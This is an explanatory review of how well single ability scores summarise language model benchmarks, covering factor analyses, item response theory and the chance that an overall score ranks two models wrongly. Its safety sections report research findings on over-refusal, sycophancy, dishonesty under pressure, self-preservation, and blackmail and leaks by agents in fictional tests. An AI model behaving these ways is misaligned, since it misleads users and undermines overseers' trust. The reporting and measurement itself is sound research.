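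A single trait fitted to all six benchmarks together could misrepresent a model's performance on one of them. TruthfulQA, one of the six, asks about common misconceptions and marks a model down for repeating them. Amber-6.7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, got worse at TruthfulQA as training went on. But when Hofmann and colleagues estimated its ability from TruthfulQA with the formula they had fitted to all six benchmarks, the estimate went up.

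The single trait reflected what most questions had in common, so the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend and little to those that went against it. The formula also required every discrimination to be positive, so it could not represent a question that models get wrong more often as they improve. This is a serious problem for anyone who cares about truthfulness, because the score did not show a decline that was in the data.

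*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) also separates truthfulness from other abilities. Its three factors are quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense about procedures, and resistance to misconceptions. The questions that stand out on these factors come from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA respectively. The paper uses three factors because that structure stayed stable and interpretable across random splits of the data, so three isn't an independent count of the dimensions. Each factor also largely follows one benchmark and may therefore partly reflect question format.

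In Burnell and colleagues' data, by contrast, TruthfulQA loaded almost entirely on the reasoning factor, alongside mathematics. Instruction tuning may explain the difference. Hofmann and colleagues kept only models without it, while Burnell and colleagues included models with and without it. If instruction tuning improves both reasoning and truthfulness, the two will rise together in a mixed sample. Whether a benchmark loads on the general factor can therefore depend on which models are sampled.

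MMLU gives the clearest case of a small second dimension. Using data from 1,000 leaderboard models and a fixed division of subjects into two groups, Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in scientific and technical subjects and ability in all the others. They found practically no chance that the true correlation is above 0.99, so the two abilities are not identical.

They also hid 5% of the answers, and the two-trait fit predicted these better than the one-trait fit did. The total log-likelihood improved by 243.6, far too much to be luck. But averaged over about 700,000 hidden answers, the improvement is about 0.0003 per answer, while guessing 50% every time gives a log loss of 0.69 per answer. For most of these models, a single MMLU score loses very little information. The exceptions were mainly models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose scientific ability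 was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its ability in other subjects.

Paquin and Jain report that 11 of the 50 models with the best overall MMLU scores, or 22%, drop out of the top 50 when models are ranked only on scientific and technical subjects. When they drew random groups of subjects of the same size, the loss was about the same, at 22.4%. The loss therefore seems to come from using a smaller test made of whole subjects, and there's no sign that science is special.

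A single scale fits less well across languages than across subjects. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages and fitted the formulas separately in each. The questions' order of difficulty was moderately similar across languages. Under the one-parameter formula, the correlation between two languages averaged 0.50, but it was 0.72 for German and Russian and only 0.19 for French and Telugu. Discrimination was barely correlated between languages, with an average of about 0.10.

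Two halves of the model pool gave similar estimates within a language, so poor estimation can't fully explain the instability. It was also concentrated in particular questions rather than spread evenly across a language. On a translated version of MMLU, difficulty was more stable for science and medicine questions than for business or humanities questions.

Dhar and colleagues tested the items, not the number of traits, so their results don't prove that each language requires a separate ability. But if item discriminations differ between languages, an ability score that weights English questions by their discriminations may poorly summarize how the same models perform in Telugu or Swahili.

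### Why the percentages cannot be compared

These figures (82% for three factors in 2023, 66% for one in 2024, 90% for one in 2026) are not reliable evidence of a trend, because the studies computed them in different ways. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which spreads the variance more evenly among them. Ilić and Gignac counted only the variance that belongs to the general factor in a bifactor model. Krakauer used the first principal component, which tends to give a higher figure.

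The average correlation between tests allows a rough conversion. If K tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component must account for at least

(1 + (K − 1) r) / K

of the variance. Applied to the three studies, this gives:

| Study | Tests | Average correlation | Published share | Minimum for first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 | 0.56 | 33%, 31% and 17% | 58% |
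| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 0.73 | 66% | 75% |
| Krakauer, time trend removed | 5 | 0.71 | 77% | 77% |

By the same measure, the study known for finding three factors also has a first dimension that explains more than half the variance, and the other two are nearly identical. One table can have both a large general dimension and several narrower ones.

The studies wouldn't be fully comparable even if they used the same measure, because their tests differ. School arithmetic, competition mathematics and exam questions have more in common than any of them has with watching a video or operating a computer. Epoch AI's lower figure of about half comes from a much broader set of tests, all created since 2023. With the same models, adding a sixth mathematics benchmark to a set of five would raise the first component's share, while adding a test of spoken conversation would probably lower it.

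Missing scores are another source of differences. No one runs every model on every benchmark, and Krakauer's full table was only 42% complete. Krakauer kept only the models with complete results, which halved the sample and may have favoured well-known models. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If a model has an unusual strength that nobody has tested, this method gives it a score typical of similar models, so it will tend to hide specialisation.

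### One ability, or many that improve together

A general factor is a pattern in scores that quite different causes could produce. Epoch AI distinguishes two possibilities, which would result in much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

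Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for more than a century. As Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general intelligence explains why test scores correlate, and Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that overlap between tests would be enough to explain it. To illustrate Thomson's point with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 independent skills, each test draws on a random 60 of them, and a score is the sum of the skills it uses. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With 12 such tests, the first component would account for about 63% of the variance, close to the published figures for language models, even though the example contains no general ability.

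Hardy and colleagues suggest that language models in particular might have one dominant trait because developers train nearly all of them first to continue text from the internet. This shared objective may outweigh whatever later training adds. This is plausible, but Burnell and colleagues' results are evidence against a simple version of it. In their sample, skill at predicting text had a correlation of only 0.22 with reasoning, with a confidence interval that included zero. Instruction tuning might have hidden a stronger link, since instruction-tuned models tended to reason better and predict text worse.

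Amber-6.7B is also hard to reconcile with the strict deep reading, because if training raised a single ability that governs everything, truthfulness should have gone up with the rest. Epoch AI also sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The amount developers spend on specialised training data is also some evidence for that reading, although skills learned from such data might still transfer widely.

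However, larger models tend to do better at many things at once. Model size had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample, and the logarithm of size had correlations of between 0.49 and 0.70 with all three factors in Burnell and colleagues' sample. If making a model bigger improves abilities that nobody worked on separately, those abilities aren't fully independent. But the bigger models on a leaderboard often also have more training data and better-funded developers, and these studies can't separate the effects of size, data and funding. Removing the time trend, as Krakauer did, doesn't separate them either, because at any given date a rich developer can afford to work on more abilities than a poor one.

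Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that they can't have been trained on, and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. They should if the deep reading is right, but there is no reason to expect it if the contingent reading is. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. New benchmarks also attract attention when the leading models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect.

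An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could give several copies of one model the same amount of extra training, each in a different domain, and then test every copy in all the domains. If training in mathematics improved legal reasoning and computer use nearly as much as it improved mathematics, that would favour the deep reading. If each copy improved only in its own domain, that would favour the contingent reading. Varying a model's size while holding its training data fixed would also help.

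The cause of the correlations makes little difference for ranking existing models, because the correlations are there whatever produced them. It matters more for a new model with an unusual history, such as one that a small company trained almost entirely on mathematics. If the deep reading is right, a high score on a few mathematics benchmarks is good evidence that the model will also write sound code and answer legal questions well. Under the contingent reading, the score supports that prediction only if the company has also worked on code and law, which it probably hasn't.

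## How often one score puts two models in the wrong order

A share of variance is hard to use when choosing between two models. If a general factor explains 80% of the variance and model A is higher on it than model B, the probability that A is better at coding still depends on how closely coding ability follows overall ability and on how far apart the two models are.

### From a correlation to a chance

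Suppose that overall ability and ability in one domain both follow bell curves across models, with a correlation of r. For two models picked at random, the chance that their overall order is also their order in the domain is

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, proposed this probability to make correlations easier to understand. East Carolina University's *CL* illustrates it with Karl Pearson's data from 1896, in which the heights of fathers and sons had a correlation of 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is only a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

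The formula comes from the geometry of two differences, A's overall ability minus B's and A's domain ability minus B's. The order stays the same when both differences have the same sign. The domain difference equals r times the overall difference plus an independent remainder. Each pair of models can be a point on a graph, with the overall difference on one axis and the remainder, rescaled to the same spread, on the other. The points are then equally dense in every direction from the origin.

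One line through the centre of the cloud separates the pairs in which A is better overall from those in which B is, and another does the same for the domain. The angle between the lines has a cosine of r. The overall score gives the wrong order in the domain for pairs in the two opposite wedges between the lines. At r = 0.9 the angle is about 26 degrees, so the wedges contain 26/180 of the pairs, or about 14%.

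| Correlation r | Shared variance r² | Same order | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 70% | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 90% | 0.53 |

The last column measures how much the overall order tells us about the domain order. Without a score, either order is equally likely, and the uncertainty is one bit, as for a coin toss. If the overall order is right with probability p, the remaining uncertainty is

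H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and the score has supplied 1 − H(p) bits. Even a correlation of 0.9, which most researchers would call very high, supplies only 0.41 bits and loses the other 0.59.

Counting every error equally makes the score look worse than it is for some purposes. Most errors involve two models that are close in the domain, so picking the wrong one makes little difference. Under the same assumptions, choosing the model with the higher overall ability gives, on average, r times the improvement over a random choice that choosing by domain ability would give. At r = 0.9, a company would pick the worse model 14% of the time but still get 90% of the available improvement. This is little help to someone who needs the order itself, for example to label preference pairs.

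The same formula converts published shares of variance into shares of pairs in the wrong order. If a factor explains a share v of the variance in a benchmark, its correlation with that benchmark is √v. Estimates of v from different studies run from about 50% to 90%, which implies that the overall order is wrong for about a quarter of random pairs on a typical benchmark at the low end and about a tenth at the high end. Even the correlation of 0.965 that Paquin and Jain found within MMLU implies that about one pair in 12 changes order between scientific subjects and the rest.

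### What the size of the gap adds

Random pairs include many in which one model is far better than the other, but people usually choose between models that are close. Let Δ be the gap in overall ability, in standard deviations. As Lancaster University's *The Bivariate Normal Distribution* explains, knowing one of two such variables shifts the expected value of the other in proportion to r and leaves a variance of 1 − r². The expected gap in the domain is therefore rΔ, and the two models' separate remainders add a variance of 2(1 − r²), which gives

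P(same order, given Δ) = Φ( rΔ / √(2(1 − r²)) )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

| Correlation r | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 54% | 60% | 70% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 68% | 83% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 77% | 93% | over 99% |

At r = 0.9, an overall gap of 0.2 standard deviations gives only 0.04 bits of information about the domain order, while a gap of 1 gives 0.63. Being 90% sure of the domain order requires an overall gap of about 0.9 standard deviations at r = 0.9, 1.4 at r = 0.8 and 2.4 at r = 0.6. The average for random pairs looks so good because half of them are at least 0.95 standard deviations apart, but neighbours on a leaderboard are usually much closer.

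The average also depends on which models are compared, since correlations are lower among closely matched models. If r is 0.9 in a wide pool, it is only about 0.72 in a group whose overall abilities vary half as much, and the share of random pairs in the right order falls from 86% to about 76%. The chance for any particular two models stays the same, because the gap between them doubles when measured in standard deviations, which offsets the lower correlation. The formula that includes the gap is therefore better for choosing between two known models.

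### Errors in the scores and a check on real rankings

Both formulas describe true abilities, but test scores also contain random error, which lowers correlations. If the true correlation is 0.9 and 90% of the variance in each set of scores is real, the scores correlate at only 0.81, and about 20% of random pairs change order instead of 14%. Some apparent reversals between domains are therefore caused only by test error. But error in the overall score also makes it less accurate as a guide to true domain ability. In this example, it would put about 17% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 14% if it had no error.

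Longer tests make ranking errors less likely. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, proves that the expected disagreement between two independent benchmarks of equal size falls exponentially as they grow. The rate depends on the smallest performance gap between any two models, so the closest pair needs the longest test to rank reliably.

The assumption of bell curves can also fail, for instance when many models score close to zero or full marks. Counting the pairs of models that both measures put in the same order avoids this assumption. As *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out, Kendall's tau is a rescaled version of the share of such pairs. Without ties, that share is (1 + τ)/2, whatever the distribution of scores.

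*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so on average 76% of model pairs were in the same order on both. The first principal component explained 70% of the variance. If all pairs of benchmarks were equally correlated, their correlation would be about 0.69. The formula then predicts that 74% of model pairs would be in the same order, which is slightly low but close enough to be useful.

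Agreement between individual benchmarks varied widely around this average. Tau was −0.11 between NQ-Open, which asks factual questions, and WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so more than half the pairs of models changed order. Tau was 0.55 between the two mathematics benchmarks, lower than the average of 0.64 between mathematics and commonsense reasoning. Replacing an overall score with a single benchmark from the right domain may therefore not help much.

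Krakauer's correlations between eight benchmarks, which do not remove the effect of release date, vary in the same way. The mean correlation, 0.82, corresponds to two benchmarks ranking 81% of model pairs in the same order. The highest, 0.96, corresponds to 91%, and the lowest, 0.42 between WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning) and MATH, corresponds to only 64%.

### Two families of small models

Geng and colleagues tested several small models on 11 benchmarks before using some of them to generate preference data. Comparing three of these models is enough to show when an average score is a good guide to individual benchmarks. Two are from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and one is from Meta's Llama 3.2 family. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

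| Benchmark | Skill | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 69.5 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| PopQA | Knowledge | 15.7 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 63.1 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 77.7 | 75.7 | 66.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Following instructions | 17.8 | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 64.0 | 76.5 | 44.2 |
| BigBenchHard | Reasoning | 57.6 | 61.6 | 45.9 |
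| DROP | Reasoning | 31.5 | 48.5 | 14.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 57.2 | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 90.5 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| HumanEval+ | Coding | 87.4 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| **Average** | | **57.5** | **55.5** | **45.8** |

Qwen 3B has a higher average than Llama 3B but scores lower on five of the 11 benchmarks. The difference on AlpacaEval 2 is small enough to be noise, but Llama's leads of 12.5 points on IFEval and 17.0 on DROP are too large for that. Someone who chose between the two by their averages would get the one that scored worse at following precise instructions. Qwen 3B does score higher than Qwen 1.5B on all 11 benchmarks, although its lead on PopQA is only 0.3 points.

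The gap formula's predictions roughly match the actual results. Across these three models and the two smaller ones in the same table, Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B, the averages have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so Qwen 3B leads Llama 3B by about 0.2 standard deviations and Qwen 1.5B by a little over 1. With r = 0.9, the formula predicts that Qwen 3B will win about seven benchmarks against Llama 3B and 10 or 11 against Qwen 1.5B. It actually won six and 11. Five models are too few to estimate the standard deviation or r properly, so this is only an illustration.

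Models with nearly equal averages can differ even more on individual benchmarks. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the larger model that Geng and colleagues went on to train, averaged 57.2, almost the same as Qwen 3B. But it scored much lower than Qwen 3B on MATH (31.2 against 63.1) and much higher on DROP (61.2 against 31.5).

These comparisons overstate how well the average predicts each benchmark, because the average includes that benchmark. Without MATH, Llama 3B leads by 57.0 to 56.9, so the average of the other ten benchmarks would put the wrong model first for mathematics. When each benchmark is compared with the average of the other ten, the average gives the wrong order on six benchmarks instead of five. This effect can be substantial. If 11 benchmarks were uncorrelated and had equal variance, each would still have a correlation of about 0.30 with their average, enough to put 60% of random pairs in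 the right order. A fair test of an ability score should leave the domain being predicted out of the score.

### Size within a family, and differences between families

The two comparisons differ in model family as well as in the size of the gap. Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B come from the same developer and generation, whereas Llama 3B comes from another company. Llama 3B's average is 9.7 points above Qwen 1.5B's, nearly as large as the gap between the two Qwen models, yet it scores lower on MATH and both coding benchmarks. Among all five small models, only one of the 44 comparisons within a family contradicts the order of the averages (Qwen 1.5B scores lower than Qwen 0.5B on DROP), compared with 15 of the 66 between families. The wider gaps within families explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

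*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* argues that one model family may seem better than another because its developer trained it on more data relevant to the test. Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they fine-tuned every model on the same examples from a benchmark before testing it, agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. The higher figure applies to people who will fine-tune a model for a particular task, and the lower one to people who use a model as it comes, since the differences in training still affect their results.

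Zhang and colleagues found that rankings also disagreed strongly within model families, so a shared brand name doesn't make the overall order reliable. For Qwen models alone, the first component explained 74% of the variance before fine-tuning, barely more than the 70% for all models. But their 26 Qwen models came from three generations and included versions with and without instruction tuning. Geng and colleagues' table compares different sizes of one generation, all instruction-tuned, which is a much better case for using size as a guide.

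Models with a wide gap between their scores are also less likely to change order under smaller changes to the test. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had 15 models summarise legal texts with three different prompts. The average tau between the rankings was 0.683, so about 16% of pairs changed order even though the task was the same. The changes were mostly among mid-ranked models with similar scores, while the best and worst groups stayed apart.

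But two models can be far apart in one domain and close overall. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) compared six models as judges in eight languages. GPT-4o scored about 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English but 11 points lower in Spanish. Seven of the 15 pairs of models changed order between at least two languages. That share isn't comparable with the 14% from the formula, because eight languages give each pair of models 28 chances to show a reversal. Still, someone who tested the judges only in English could choose the wrong one for Spanish, even with a large English lead.

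## Whether safety behaviour follows a single trait

A model that can solve an equation will usually solve it when asked. Safety tests mostly measure what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. It may be able to help with a crime but refuse, or be able to give the right answer but give a wrong one because the user seems to prefer it. A single score could therefore fail in two ways. The safety behaviours might not correlate with each other, or they might correlate with each other but not with capability.

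### An audit of one refusal benchmark

Stewart and colleagues used results from HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five safety benchmarks, to look for one general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five benchmarks could plausibly measure such a tendency, but on three the average pass rate is 92% to 94%, so the models hardly differ. Their audit therefore uses the fourth, HarmBench, where the average is 67%. Of its 398 usable items, 199 make a harmful request directly (standard items), 99 put the request inside a longer scenario (contextual items), and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two AI judges mark each response, which passes only if both give it full marks.

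If one tendency lies behind all these refusals, one trait should predict the hidden answers about as well as several do. It predicts them worse:

| Fit to 81 models | Traits | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter (2PL) | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter, with guessing | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, any item on any trait | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Rasch, one trait per type of request | 3 | 0.263 |
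| 2PL, one trait per type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one trait per harm domain | 7 | 0.255 |

The 0.470 in the first row greatly exaggerates the contrast. The 2PL contains the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the visible answers at least as well. But the published AIC values imply a log-loss on those answers of about 0.47 for the 2PL and 0.31 for the Rasch model, so the fitting procedure probably failed. The fair comparisons are 0.322 with 0.258, or 0.330 with 0.263 if both fits use the Rasch formula.

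On the first of these, the probability the fit typically gives to what a model actually did rises from 72% to 77%. That gain is modest, but roughly 200 times the gain per answer that Paquin and Jain got from splitting MMLU into two groups of subjects. The three-factor fit also did better in all five splits, by between 0.060 and 0.067, so the result doesn't depend on which answers were hidden. This is weaker evidence about new models, because every split contains the same 81 models, many of them closely related.

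Much of the gain comes from copyright requests. Ability on standard requests correlates at 0.785 with ability on contextual ones, but ability on copyright requests correlates at only 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. By the formula for random pairs, two models would change order about 21% of the time between standard and contextual requests, and about 35% of the time between standard and copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised the text in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can pass an item that asks for them without refusing.

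Removing the copyright items shrank the gain to 0.293 against 0.278. The two-trait model still did better in every split, so something separates direct requests from requests inside a scenario. That might be a second disposition or an effect of long prompts. The one-trait baseline was again a 2PL. It behaved much better this time, but there is no Rasch fit to check it against.

### Differences between OpenAI and Anthropic

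OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had similar overall pass rates on HarmBench, 87% and 89%. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on the single score, the two developers' models still differed on 13 items. When they gave each type of request its own score and matched on those scores instead, only one of the 13 differences remained. A second method found differences on 17 items with the single score and on two with the separate scores. One would expect this if the developers' models have different profiles across request types that add up to similar totals.

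But matching models on separate scores can hide a real difference between them. If one developer's models are much stricter about copyright, matching on copyright scores removes that difference from the comparison.

The counts of 13 and one come from a cutoff so strict that even one false alarm is unlikely. Under a looser cutoff, which each item has a 5% chance of crossing by luck, the number of flagged items fell only from 94 to 50, and luck alone would produce about 20. Some developer differences therefore probably remain within each type of request, although related models could inflate the count of 50 too.

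These results all depend on the two AI judges, GPT-4o and a large Llama model, and on counting anything as a failure unless both judges gave it full marks. HarmBench's own scoring program might give a different pattern.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a larger study covering more kinds of behaviour, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They labelled the three factors as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

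They also fitted traits directly to the items and predicted all the answers of models left out of the fit, which is harder than predicting single hidden answers. The average log-loss per answer fell from 0.416 with one trait to 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four. This is strong evidence for a second trait and weaker evidence for a third.

Ability on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, another test of harmful requests. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal by rewarding a model for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model can therefore score higher on the first two by refusing more of everything. In a sense this is a single trait, strictness, but a stricter model isn't always safer or better, so scores on such benchmarks partly cancel out when averaged. Across all eight benchmarks,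 the mean correlation was only 0.10.

Truthfulness was nearly independent of refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. That number warrants some caution because the factors line up with how the benchmarks were scored. Language models scored all four benchmarks on the strictness factor, a search for set phrases scored both on the contextual harm factor, and smaller scoring programs scored both on the truthfulness factor. One of the two benchmarks on the truthfulness factor is, unexpectedly, a test of harmful requests.

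In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to find out what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. Whether both used an AI judge for scoring was a strong predictor, and once they accounted for it, sharing a label such as "reasoning" or "refusal" no longer helped. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, and some correlations for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were negative. But refusal and over-refusal were negatively correlated in their data too, so that result doesn't depend on one choice of models and tests.

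*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports a conflicting result, with almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 open-weight models. If the true correlation were −0.7, a sample of 21 models would seldom show one near zero by chance. The difference more likely comes from the paper's different set of benchmarks, or from its adjustment for how toxic each set of prompts is. The paper still describes Llama models as strict on both harmless and harmful requests, and DeepSeek and Qwen models as permissive on both, which is the same trade-off across model families.

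Refusal scores may measure the provider's filter as well as the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that a model writes from requests that the provider's filter blocks. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Anthropic's Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the model's apparent over-refusal came from the filter.

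### Evidence for one alignment factor

The strongest evidence for a single trait comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. In many scenarios, behaving well had a downside, such as disappointing a user who claimed expertise. One factor explained 60.2% of the variance. With 24 models and 37 unrelated behaviours, the first component would be expected to explain only about 14%. The notable exception was self-preservation, where higher scores were associated with lower general alignment.

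This general factor also correlated with capability, at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models. If that correlation holds more widely, an ability score would correctly predict which of two random models is better aligned about 76% of the time.

One model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged every scenario, so a good general impression of a model's answers may have raised all of their scores. The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.84, but it agreed poorly with them on which specific failings had occurred (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect), as one might expect if general impressions drive the scores. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which reports a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness in Gemini models, has the same problem because one judge gave both scores in a single step. In addition, 94% of the untruthfulness scores were at the minimum.

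The result also depends on which behaviours are tested. Petrova and Burden's six categories don't include over-refusal, which moves in the opposite direction to the other scores in the studies of refusal. Capability is also hard to separate from the developer's work on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI built the top five models, and both companies spend heavily on safety training as well as on capability. Within the Mistral family, the largest model scored lowest, at 2.92 out of 5, while the smallest scored 3.05.

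A developer also can't use correlations between models to predict what will happen when training changes one behaviour in one model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, prompted or trained three models to show one of 24 traits at a time and measured the effect on the others. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the target, and three clusters of traits accounted for about half the variance. Training on examples of cooperation, for instance, raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on average. They ran each combination only once, but the linked traits were clearly not all good ones.

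### Safety scores that rise with capability

The comparison with capability comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) in *Safetywashing*, a term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the first principal component of scores on 12 benchmarks, and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models behaved more safely.

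| Relation | What the benchmark tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Rises | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Rises | Questions about social groups that the text answers (BBQ) | 0.77 |
| Weak | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Weak | Avoiding stereotypes in sentences | 0.29 |
| Weak | Confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
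| Weak | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Weak | Questions about social groups that the text leaves open (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Falls | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Falls | Resisting sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Falls | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

With 26 models, two unrelated scores would have a correlation above 0.39 or below -0.39 about one time in 20, so most of the weak correlations could be zero. The models, which include Llama 2, are also old, and developers have since worked on several of these behaviours.

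The safety behaviours that improve with capability are mostly things a model can get right by knowing or reasoning more. For example, in one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

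Changing the formula used to measure a behaviour can also move it from one group to another. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 90% scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only because one is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure that leaves accuracy out.

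### Honesty and sycophancy

Honesty and accuracy give quite different results when researchers measure them separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks models factual questions to find out what they believe and tests whether they state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Compute usually rises with capability, though they aren't the same. Someone using an ability score to predict "truthfulness" could therefore mistake the more knowledgeable model for the more honest one.

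Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, once seemed to increase steadily with model size. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), early tests found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Newer tests distinguish several kinds of sycophancy, such as giving in over many turns of conversation and excessively praising users' view of themselves, and the results are now mixed.

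*SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that interpret images and found that the larger ones were much less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up correct judgements under false pressure 18% of the time and GPT-4.1 13% of the time. But GPT-4.1's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it was firmer, because it had accepted most statements as true from the start and had little room to agree further.

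A single model's sycophancy can vary widely between languages. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. On TruthfulQA, a Qwen model did so 64% of the time in English, its most accurate language, and 10% of the time in Japanese, its least accurate. A Llama model did so often in every language, while a GPT model rarely did in any. The older finding that sycophancy rises with capability may still hold for some model families, but it isn't a safe rule for current models.

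Desai and colleagues found that two more groups of benchmarks, on privacy and unsafe behaviour, have strong negative correlations with capability. Safety scores for hazardous knowledge also fall as capability rises, almost by definition, because a model that knows more biology also knows more of the biology that could do harm.

### Refusal depends more on the developer than on size

Refusal does not vary consistently with model size. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested refusals of politically sensitive requests and found no effect of parameter count. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the most inclined to refuse outright, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was the most inclined to comply. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about false refusals in 16 models. One 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly refused 17% of the prompts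 in one task, while a model of the same size two generations later refused almost none.

Safety can still vary with size within a single model family. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that the share of unsafe responses from Google's Gemma 3 models rose from 6.2% for the smallest to 14.5% for the largest. The largest model often began with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful answer in full.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models as agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks with tools, and measured their capability by MMLU and GPQA scores. Across about 20 models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16 when they expanded that comparison to 40 models. The correlation with resisting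 attempts to get round refusals rose from 0.08 to 0.34.

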